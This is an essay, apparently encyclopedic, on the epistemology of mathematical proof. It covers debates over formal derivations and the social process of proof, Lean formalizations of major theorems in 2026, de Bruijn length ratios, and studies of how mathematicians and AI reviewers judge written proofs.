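In a 2004 paper, Jody Azzouni argues that a written proof convinces other mathematicians that a formal derivation exists, without being an abbreviation of it. He uses this to explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. Alama and Kahle, in *Checking proofs*, count the finished formalizations of major theorems as evidence for his view, but add that they don't settle the matter. The formalizations show that the derivations exist, but not that anyone believed the theorems for that reason.

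Two objections apply to more than one of these versions. Fenner Tanswell points out that a written proof usually has many formalizations, often in different systems, so it is hard to say which one the proof stands for. Avigad replies that having many formalizations helps, because the written proof is then more likely to be good evidence that at least one derivation exists. Brendan Larvor argues that if a written proof is just a string of symbols, it is an incomplete formal proof and the standard view is trivial, but if it also has meaning, a formal derivation leaves something out.

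### Proof as a social process

The best-known attack on the idea that a written proof stands for a formal derivation came from three computer scientists, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) argued against program verification, which tries to prove formally that a program meets its specification. Supporters of verification wanted programming to be more like mathematics, but the three replied that mathematics doesn't work by formal proof.

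They call a proof "a message". A mathematician tells colleagues about it, circulates a draft and then submits it to a journal, and at each stage people may lose interest or find a mistake. Those who believe the result restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Confidence in a result grows through this process. When a proof is wrong, another mathematician finds the error, as Heawood did eleven years after Kempe published his 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem.

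A program verification cannot go through any of this because nobody wants to read it. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code, gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED", and can only believe it blindly or not at all.

They accepted that derivations exist. They held that mathematicians who accept a theorem think formal logic could demonstrate it, although for almost all theorems nobody ever will, but they did not think mathematicians' confidence in the theorem comes from this.

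Their forecasts have held up poorly. They thought fully automatic verification was impossible, partly because some formal proofs must be far too long. They cited a result that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a simple theory would have to fill the observable universe. But that result covers every formula, including the hardest, and mathematicians need proofs only of the theorems they care about. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that the central claim, that mathematics gets its trustworthiness from readers, survives because it never depended on machines being unable to check proofs.

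Some mathematicians and philosophers also argue that proofs matter for the understanding they provide, as well as for establishing truth. In a 1999 paper, Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. He also thought that formalizing a proof cuts its connection with its subject, such as groups or manifolds, and leaves only symbols and rules. The topologist William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a massive computation, arose mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they wanted understanding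 rather than a list.

### Whether a good proof has to be formally correct

Weatherall and Wolfson draw on this tradition to argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They use "epistemic value" to mean whatever makes a proof do what mathematicians want proofs to do.

The case against sufficiency is easy to accept. A derivation may establish something nobody has a reason to care about, or something important without giving human readers any idea why it holds. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that many supporters of the standard view would agree.

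Necessity is harder to refute. An accepted proof that nobody could formalize would refute it, but Weatherall and Wolfson doubt that one exists, because logicians would design a new formal system if existing ones couldn't express a good argument. One of their weaker claims is that no particular system is required. For instance, Gentzen's proof that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent uses a form of induction that goes beyond those axioms. This claim is compatible with the views of Avigad and Azzouni, who don't tie correctness to a single system.

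A 2024 draft of the same paper develops two more. It describes failed proofs that greatly helped mathematics. Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) founded algebraic topology but was full of errors, and one of its false claims led him to the Poincaré conjecture. According to an old joke, Solomon Lefschetz never stated a false theorem or gave a correct proof. These examples show that a mistaken argument can be valuable. But the standard view is about what makes a proof correct, and Weatherall and Wolfson concede that a seriously mistaken argument isn't a proof.

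The draft also observes that mathematicians almost never settle a disagreement by formalizing the disputed argument. That was true for most of the history, but there were already exceptions. Referees were only "99% certain" of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, so Hales started a project to formalize it and finished in 2014. Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he wasn't sure of it, and got one in 2022. The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, does fit the draft's observation. A journal published the proof in 2021, but most mathematicians don't accept it, and nobody has formalized it.

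Avigad thinks that if correctness is separate from formal derivation, it is hard to explain why formalization succeeds so often. Weatherall and Wolfson answer that logicians built formal systems to fit the proofs mathematicians already accepted. On their view, a sound written proof can be formalized because the systems are good, but its soundness doesn't come from them. This disagreement makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on Lean, because on either view, as Weatherall and Wolfson grant, if every attempt to formalize a proof fails, the proof probably has something wrong with it.

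The dispute is therefore partly about words. In *What is Mathematical Rigor?*, Burgess and De Toffoli describe the puzzle that mathematicians and logicians have very different notions of proof yet end up agreeing about what is provable.

### DeMillo and Lipton return to the argument

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton, two of the 1979 paper's three authors, responded with a sequel, *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), in which they call the release industrial pollution. They complain that arguments now take almost no effort to produce with AI, while the attention needed to assess them is as scarce as ever. They raise three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility, to relying on machine-checked proofs.

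The specification problem is that Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what it should. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. Euler assumed that such a solid has no holes or cavities. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about another century to find the right definition. If an AI system gets a definition slightly wrong, it can produce a correct proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

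Kallel and El Louadi, drawing on the philosopher James Fetzer, explain why no software will remove the need for a person to judge whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A program can check the match only if the question is also put in formal terms, and someone then has to judge whether that second formal version matches the original question.

The best reply is to accept this and make the judgement easier. In OpenAI's release of ten Lean-checked results in August 2026, Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements took up only 0.26% of the code. People can also settle a statement before anyone has a proof, as they did with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one. If that value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false merely because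 of the assigned value. Two mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point anyway. The statement had been in place for years when a proof arrived in November 2026.

Most statements don't get that much attention. OpenAI's ten results came with 218 definitions of their own, many for notions that Mathlib already covers. One result was a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, and after four weeks experts were still arguing over whether it satisfied a condition of the conjecture. So this objection holds, at least for results with new definitions. It also applies to proofs written by people. Euler's definition was at fault in a written proof, and the social process took a hundred years to correct it.

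Lean is itself software, so it also needs checking, and so does whatever checks it. DeMillo and Lipton say a user has to trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that inspecting a program isn't enough if the tools that compile it can't be trusted, and they point to faults in Lean that came to light in the summer of 2026. They add that one false theorem in a shared library would make it possible to prove anything.

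Part of the list is wrong, because the kernel's check makes it unnecessary to trust the language model's reasoning, and the translation matters only for the statement and its definitions. The rest of the objection is right, but it shows only that the check is fallible, as a referee is. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, cite the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's answer that "you can choose your level of paranoia", meaning that anyone who suspects a fault can run the check again on another machine or with different software. Refereeing has no equally easy way to lower the risk of error further.

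DeMillo and Lipton question the use of a proof that no one can read, even if the statement is right and the software is perfect. They say it transmits a single bit, verified or not verified, and is worth no more than knowing the trillionth digit of π.

This underrates both the bit and the proof. Number theorists have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". DeMillo and Lipton correctly say that these results stay valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, but nobody can drop the "if" until someone proves the hypothesis.

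Formalizing a proof can also show more than whether it is correct. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a sixty-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof and suggested checking it in Lean. The attempt got stuck at a step where the paper assumed that an expression that isn't the square of a polynomial can never equal a square number. This doesn't follow, because t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow from one missing claim, and Fukui could then see that the paper didn't prove that claim.

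Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, adds that formalizing a theorem can teach people something about it. In a project on sphere packing, Lee and others avoided some difficult technical results by finding a more direct argument for one step. A formal proof also lets its author change a number in the theorem and see which steps fail. But these benefits went to people who worked closely with the formal text. If an AI system writes the Lean code and nobody studies it, nobody gets these benefits, and DeMillo and Lipton's argument has some merit.

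They propose a test rather than a ban on Lean proofs. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for its meetings, so an AI company should pick one theorem and send someone to explain it, defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. This is a good test of understanding, but it can't decide whether a theorem is true. Levent Alpöge, who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working on it with Claude, wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, so he might well have failed the test even with a correct proof.

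### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects on more personal grounds in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but thinks that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows a picture of proof from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in which a prover tries to establish a claim and a skeptic refuses to believe it unless forced to. In this picture, Lean is a mechanical skeptic, but Friedman doesn't count himself as knowing a theorem until he has played the skeptic himself and been convinced.

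The usual reply is that anyone can repeat a Lean check instead of taking an authority's word. The Riemann hypothesis provided a large-scale test. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code, which anyone could check without knowing or trusting Alpöge. Within a day, Fukui reports, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules, listed the axioms and ran a separately written kernel over the result. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

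Friedman could accept all of this and keep his objection, because someone who reruns the check has better evidence that the theorem is true but still hasn't seen why. Tanswell and Berg distinguish being justified in believing a theorem, as someone can be on an expert's word, from having a mathematical justification for it. For mathematical justification, they discuss a condition proposed by Kenny Easwaran, that a relevant expert should become convinced just by considering the steps of the proof, which nobody will do for seventeen million lines.

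However, this standard is very demanding. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no one can take in the whole of it. Most mathematicians accept it on the word of others. If that is an appeal to authority, mathematicians made such appeals long before Lean, and Lean is a better authority than a few specialists because anyone can test it.

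### Truth, validity and understanding

Separating three questions resolves much of the disagreement: whether the theorem is true, whether a particular argument for it is valid, and whether anyone understands it. The answers vary independently. Kempe's argument was invalid, but the four-colour theorem is true. Fukui's argument has a gap, and the question about magic squares is still open. The Riemann hypothesis was known to be true before anyone had written out a proof for human readers.

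A formal derivation shows that a theorem is true, provided that the axioms are acceptable, the checker worked and the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem. On the question of truth, then, both the standard view and the practice of trusting Lean are well supported.

Whether a derivation shows that a written argument is valid depends on how closely it follows that argument. The Lean proof of Euclid's Proposition 6, for example, left Euclid's reasoning unchecked. The standard view can mislead people into thinking that any derivation of a theorem shows that the paper's proof is valid.

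Rav, Thurston and the 1979 paper were mostly concerned with understanding, which a derivation doesn't supply. People have to reach that understanding separately, and the time it takes varies a good deal. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and five mathematicians published a digested version of the argument the day the result was announced. For the Riemann hypothesis, by November 25 someone had cut the code to 112,827 lines, and three mathematicians had proposed a joint project to write a proof that people can read.

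## How much longer the formal versions are

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by a factor of about 150 in five days and still proved the same theorem, so it is hard to say how much longer a formal proof is than a written one. Since about the year 2000, researchers have used the de Bruijn factor, the size of a formal text divided by the size of the written text it formalizes. This measure works better for a textbook chapter than for a research paper.

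### The de Bruijn factor

De Bruijn noticed that translating careful mathematical prose into Automath always made it longer by about the same factor. He thought this "loss factor" might be 10 or 20, and stressed that it did not grow as the translator got further into a book. The factor can stay constant because later lines cite earlier results by name instead of repeating their proofs.

Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, turned the idea into a measurement. The written text is a file in TeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use. Dividing the two file sizes as they stand gives what Wiedijk calls the apparent factor. But file sizes depend on accidents of notation. The symbol ⇔ takes 15 characters in TeX and three in a system that writes it as `<=>`. Wiedijk therefore also compresses both files with the program gzip, which removes most repetition, and divides the compressed sizes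 to get the intrinsic factor. For Jutting's Automath translation of Landau's textbook, the calculation is:

```
               written   formal
uncompressed   189 KB    736 KB    736 / 189 = 3.9   (apparent)
compressed      42 KB    155 KB    155 /  42 = 3.7   (intrinsic)
```

Compression makes little difference here because both files shrink to a little over a fifth of their size. Wiedijk thought this was generally true, but one of the paper's own examples, four pages from a handbook on continuous lattices translated for the proof assistant Mizar, has an apparent factor of 6.7 and an intrinsic factor of 4.1.

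Neither figure includes the library. This hardly matters for Landau's book, since both the book and its translation build up the number systems from a few axioms. The Mizar text cites theorems from other Mizar files, which Wiedijk did not count. Leaving them out is fair as long as the handbook also assumes those theorems without proof.

The factor also measures what a person types, which may be much less than what the checker has to process. Jutting's translation has 13,433 lines. According to Geuvers and Nederpelt, checking it takes more than 20,000 replacements of a defined name by its definition and over 6,000 steps that apply a function to its argument. In Lean, the single word `linarith` can produce a long proof term.

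Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists intrinsic factors for nine texts. Six have factors between 3.1 and 4.1. A page about orderings of multisets has a factor of 1.3 in HOL and 1.1 in Isabelle, and a page of topological analysis has a factor of 8.8. A page of number theory has a factor of 0.44, so its formal version is less than half as long as the original. Wiedijk suspects that people choose texts that suit their system, which would explain why so many factors are close to four.

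### Four formalizations from 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, including about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate. The total excludes Mathlib, which is less than a fifth as long. Claude produced about six billion tokens (fragments of words) to write the proof, or about 460 per line, so most of the output must have been reasoning and failed attempts.

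Compiling the code, which includes having Lean check it, also took a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, to look at the proof. As Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled. Few people own the hardware to repeat a Lean check on a proof of this size.

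In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof is 43.1 million lines long and that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 24 days, directed by engineers and mathematicians. It estimates the original written proof at roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles, though Scientific American (2015) noted that some people put it closer to 10,000.

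A week later Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the formal version has about 16 million lines, for a text of about 7,500 pages.

The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture is much smaller. Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a Lean version of 33,087 lines, which the company's AI system finished about a week after OpenAI announced the result. The written proof and an overview take up about four pages in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues.

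None of these projects reports file sizes for both versions, so the best available ratio is lines of Lean per written page:

| Formalization | Lines of Lean | Written pages | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 129 (Wiles's 1995 proof) | about 100,000 |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 10,000 to 15,000 | 2,900 to 4,300 |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | about 7,500 | about 2,100 |
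| Unit distance counterexample | 33,087 | about 4 | about 8,000 |

The Stacks Project is the closest modern counterpart to Landau's book. It proves every theorem and states every assumption, so the text contains most of what the code has to prove. If a page has about 45 lines, each printed line corresponds to nearly 50 lines of Lean. Lean lines are often short, so the ratio in characters would be lower, but probably still well above four.

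The unit distance ratio is less reliable. It compares Lean code that formalizes OpenAI's original argument with a shorter digest by Alon and colleagues, which inflates the ratio. The code also assumes two textbook theorems without proof, which has the opposite effect.

### Where the length comes from

The ratio for Fermat's Last Theorem is more than twenty times the ratio for the finite simple groups, mainly because Wiles could cite far more earlier work than Claude could. As Anthropic explains, a written proof builds on centuries of published work, while a formalization starts from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized. Claude had to prove the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell that Wiles relied on, at least in the special cases that the argument needs. Buzzard adds in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code also develops Fontaine theory, a body of technique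 in number theory, and that it follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor rather than Wiles's 129 pages.

A project can get shorter because its lemmas move into a library. On June 11, 2026, a team of AI systems formalized a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge against a stronger, and therefore easier to refute, form of the unit distance conjecture. Six days later the project switched to Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code that had taken over the project's general results in number theory. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, the project's own files now hold only the construction specific to this problem and the final assembly. Those files have fewer lines than before, although the argument is the same.

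Weak automation also makes formal proofs longer. In one passage of Landau's book, N is a nonempty set of natural numbers and M is the set of numbers that are less than or equal to every element of N. Landau shows that M doesn't contain every number: if y is in N, then y + 1 is not in M, because y + 1 > y. Wiedijk prints Jutting's version, which has to derive each of these in turn:

```
y + 1 > y
y + 1 is not ≤ y
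"if y is in N, then y + 1 ≤ y" is false
y + 1 is not ≤ every element of N
```

Further lines then derive a contradiction from the assumption that M contains every number. Modern tactics can do most of this with one command. But a more powerful system doesn't always give a lower factor, because the factor also depends on the written text. Mizar is a higher-level language than Automath, yet a Mizar translation of part of a paper on image processing had an intrinsic factor of 3.1. Wiedijk attributes this to the paper being much less detailed than Landau's book. Towards the end, it lists facts that "are easily derived" without deriving them.

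AI systems write formal proofs that are longer than necessary. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) attributes this to training that rewards models only for correctness, not for brevity. It gives the example of the AI system Seed-Prover's solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which takes 4,357 lines of Lean and has 16 times as many characters as the written solution. This is an apparent de Bruijn factor of 16, about four times that of the Landau translation. Better automation does not necessarily help, because models also call powerful tactics where a simple step would do, which makes the code slow to compile.

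The Fermat code has similar excess. Anthropic estimates that about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines, or roughly 700,000, come from early attempts that failed. The Lean developer Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, while Mathlib has 8,312 files with a median length of 186. Ullrich thinks the code has so many short files probably because Prove2Me, the platform Claude used, gives each notable theorem its own file and keeps statements apart from proofs, which lets many agents work in parallel.

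A rough comparison with Mathlib suggests how much the code could be shortened. The Fermat code has about 23 lines for each theorem or lemma. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations, which works out at 21 lines each. Mathlib has fewer than seven lines for each theorem or definition. The counting methods may differ, and some theorems in the Fermat proof are much harder than a typical Mathlib lemma, but Mathlib's reviewers also insist on short proofs. Anthropic acknowledges that its code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

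### Line counts and omitted steps

Most of the 100,000 lines per page prove results that Wiles cited and other mathematicians had already proved in print, and many others are boilerplate or leftovers, so the count overstates how much Wiles omitted. A count can also understate omissions, because a tactic can fill in a dozen omitted steps and add only one word. The de Bruijn factor therefore does not measure omissions. It can even fall below 1, as it did for the page of number theory with a factor of 0.44, when the formal version is shorter than the original.

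Length is also a poor guide to the work involved. *Clawristotle* (2026) describes two formalizations by AI agents with a human directing them. One proves a research theorem about the equations of plasma physics and took 10,445 lines, ten days and about $6,300. The other proves a theorem from Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry and took half as many lines, but 35 days and about $15,000.

To count the steps a written proof omits, someone has to match the formal steps with the written ones, because line and byte totals do not show how many are missing. For the proof that n + 0 = n, four of the seven proof obligations had no counterpart in the prose.

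### How much a person has to read

A person who trusts Lean's check doesn't need to read the proof, but does need to know what it proves. In a 2025 chat thread with Mario Carneiro, the Lean user Martin Dvořák proposed counting "trusted code" separately, meaning the statement of the final theorem and every definition it depends on, directly or through other definitions (Dvořák and Carneiro, 2025). His own project had about 300 such lines, not counting basic Mathlib definitions, and he cared more about shortening those than shortening the proofs.

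The trusted code for Fermat's Last Theorem is tiny. The statement to be proved is one line about whole numbers and their powers, and a separate program confirmed that it matches the one already in Mathlib. The other 13 million lines do not affect what the theorem means.

The statement for the finite simple groups is also only a few lines long, but Xena reports that its file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files in Tau Ceti. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Many of them define the 26 sporadic groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families and are mostly not yet in Mathlib. A reader can skip the proof and about 98% of the imported code, but 5,600 lines are still a lot to check. By mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

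The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Problems, requires even more reading. A formal statement submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, even though it includes no attempt at a proof. Mathlib lacks some of the notions in the conjecture, such as the cycle class map, which connects the solution sets of polynomial equations with the topology of the space they lie in. Once human reviewers have approved such definitions for Mathlib, later readers can rely on them and have less to read.

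Assuming a theorem instead of proving it shortens the code but leaves people more statements to check. The first version of the unit distance formalization assumed about 30 outside results, and each had to match its textbook source exactly, because Lean would also accept a misstated one. Logical Intelligence had professional mathematicians review these statements, and Buzzard found errors in some of them. The final version assumes only two outside results.

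## Tests of human and AI reviewers on written proofs

Most proofs are never checked in Lean, so whether people believe them depends on human or AI reviewers who read the prose and decide which gaps are harmless. A reviewer can accept a faulty proof or reject a correct one. Researchers have counted both kinds of mistake in samples ranging from a handful of arguments to a few hundred.

### How mathematicians judge short proofs

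Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research-active mathematicians to think aloud while judging arguments in number theory. Four of the arguments were supposedly student proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Of the other four, which were harder, two had appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, one came from a colleague, and Weber had written one with a deliberate mistake. None of the eight mathematicians specialized in number theory, and only two had time for all the harder arguments.

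The mathematicians had to judge claims 225 times. They accepted the claim at once without comment in 122 cases, rejected it in 20 and could not decide in six. In the other 77 cases they hesitated and then found a reason to accept it. Only 15 of those reasons came close to a proof. Another 33 were informal explanations, and 19 came from trying examples. One mathematician checked only a = 2, where 3² + 1 = 10, before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. The claim is true, because for even a, 3ᵃ is a power of 9 and so leaves remainder 1. But a false claim that happened to hold for a = 2 would also have passed this check.

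Hamami thought that observations like these could undermine the standard view. They do not refute it, because a claim that a reader accepts with little justification may still have a routine proof. But when these readers filled a gap, they seldom worked out a derivation.

Four of the eight could not decide whether one of the published proofs was valid, because they could not justify a particular step. Those who did reach a verdict mostly agreed. The main exception was a student argument that runs, in essence:

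```
n² = 3x,  so  n·n = 3x,  so  3 divides n
```

All eight noticed that the last step needs the same theorem about primes and products as the √2 proof. Five rejected the argument, but with reservations, because they didn't know whether the student's course had already covered the theorem. The argument's validity therefore depended partly on the course it was written for. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes a related effect among nine mathematicians who judged six arguments. Their opinions of identical arguments changed depending on whether the supposed author was a student or a fellow mathematician.

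Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three and split six to six on one, which relied on "the properties of e" without specifying which definition of the exponential function it started from. One mathematician thought this proof was probably valid but worried about assumptions "hidden under the hood".

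The eye movements also suggest how experts look for missing steps. Mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more than students did, as readers might if they were working out an unstated reason connecting the lines. In the eye-tracking data, mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, only after half their reading time had passed, although Weber's participants had said that they begin by skimming a proof for its structure.

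Inglis and Alcock thought the mathematicians might have disagreed because some overlooked a problem that others saw, or because they had different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues gave 109 mathematicians a single calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). Those who had accepted the argument usually didn't change their minds after reading a reason others had given for rejecting it, which suggests that their standards differed. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians.

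One argument is too few to show how common such disagreements are. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Together, the experiments suggest that mathematicians agree about clear mistakes and ordinary proofs, and disagree about how much an author may leave out. They are weak evidence of how often a referee misses an error in a long research paper. Errors later found in published work are better evidence of that.

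### An AI reviewer that expands every step

In early 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a test of AI systems on research questions. Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the group had solved the first ten questions but not published the answers. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that AI systems had a week to work on them. The mathematician Litt told Scientific American that one could expect about two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, and the results were in line with this. The Washington Post (2026) covered a second round in June.

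Because experts examined many of the answers, First Proof also produced material for testing reviewers. In June 2026 the independent researcher Yifeng Sun assembled 21 of these AI-written proofs for *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. Eleven were valid and ten were not. Sun's reviewer is an AI agent that has to expand every step of a proof and sort whatever the step relies on under three headings. The local context contains what the proof itself has assumed or established. Outside results are theorems from elsewhere that are not trivial. Background theory covers routine facts such as the rules of arithmetic. In the √2 proof, the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" looks like this:

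```
assertion           a is even
local context       a² is even;  a is an integer (unstated)
outside results     if the square of an integer is even, so is the integer
background theory   none, apart from modus ponens
```

The agent may mark a step as verified only if it has a proof or a precise source for each outside result and has confirmed that the result applies. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a false statement or an invalid inference, and a further pass must confirm the flaw. Any other step stays open. If five rounds in a row bring no progress, the agent rejects the proof. The agent doesn't use a proof assistant, so it can still accept a bad expansion.

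Sun compared the agent with three simpler reviewers and ran each of them three times. The figures are averages:

| Reviewer | Invalid proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole text | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole text | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding every step | 0 | 3 |

All three simpler reviewers accepted one invalid proof by the AI system Aletheia. Aletheia had tried to derive a contradiction by computing the same number in two ways, once as ±1 and once as 0. The second computation used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a generalization of V − E + F. Under this rule, a space that covers another k times has k times its Euler characteristic. The rule holds for spaces built from finitely many pieces, but Aletheia applied it to spaces built from infinitely many, where it can fail. A reader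 who half remembers the rule will probably miss the error, but a reviewer who has to write down the exact theorem and check its conditions has a better chance of noticing it.

The three false alarms came from conventions that the proofs did not state. Aletheia's other answer to the same question concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group. Specialists take such groups to be linear, meaning they can be written as groups of matrices, but the general definition does not require it. The agent refused to add the assumption and so lacked a condition it needed to verify the proof. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the agent accepted the proof. The other two proofs divide by entries on the diagonal of a matrix. The stated definition allows an entry to be zero, but specialists assume in practice that all of them are positive. An author could answer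 either objection with one sentence, and anyone formalizing the proofs would have to state the assumptions anyway.

It is less clear that the three headings helped. The reviewer that read one sentence at a time without them got 18 of the 21 proofs right, the same as the agent, which caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. Both did better than the same model reading the whole text, which averaged 15.33. The results therefore support reviewing in small steps more strongly than they support this particular scheme.

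Sun also found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when asked simply for "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that the model's training included First Proof material, which is public. For the main experiment, Sun discarded runs with First Proof mentioned in their logs, but a model may have memorized material that doesn't appear in its logs.

### Sending the steps to a proof assistant

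An AI reviewer can translate each step of a proof into a formal language and have a proof assistant check it, instead of relying on its own judgement. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) does this with Isabelle. A small language model turns a sentence of the written proof into a formal claim with a proof, and Isabelle must accept it before the model moves on to the next sentence.

StepProof passed 6.1% of correct solutions to school word problems at the first attempt, compared with 5.3% when the same model translated the whole solution at once. With up to ten retries for each failed step, the pass rate rose to 27.9%. The other 72% were false alarms, and because every solution was correct, the test could not measure missed errors. The models had only eight or nine billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. The pass rate also depended on how the solutions were written.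 It doubled from 6% to 12% when Hu and colleagues lightly edited 100 number theory solutions so that the steps suited the checker.

LeanSide works much better, though on a narrower task. Its developers tried it in an undergraduate linear algebra course over 13 weeks. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one, and LeanSide splits it into small claims. It writes each claim as a Lean statement, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, before a separate component looks for the real proof. This order makes it harder for the system to replace the student's claim with one that is easier to prove. If every claim passes, another component checks whether the claims together prove the theorem. LeanSide also translates the Lean statements back into English so that students can check that their claims were interpreted correctly.

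*LeanSide* reports on 137 proofs from sessions with 23 volunteers. Experts familiar with the course found that 56 were correct, 57 contained at least one error, and 24 had only correct steps but were unfinished. The system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as wrong and another four as incomplete, so it raised false alarms on more than a quarter of them. *LeanSide* describes the rate of missed errors as very low but gives no count.

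False alarms look much rarer when counted per step. Lean could not confirm 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that the system had translated faithfully, or about 4%. But if false alarms occurred independently, a proof with eight such steps would have a 27% chance of at least one. Some came from unusual strategies, because the system relied on a library of lemmas prepared for the expected solutions. Others came from unstated types. A student in a course on matrices might write P = UΣV without saying that U, Σ and V are matrices, and LeanSide could treat them as real numbers.

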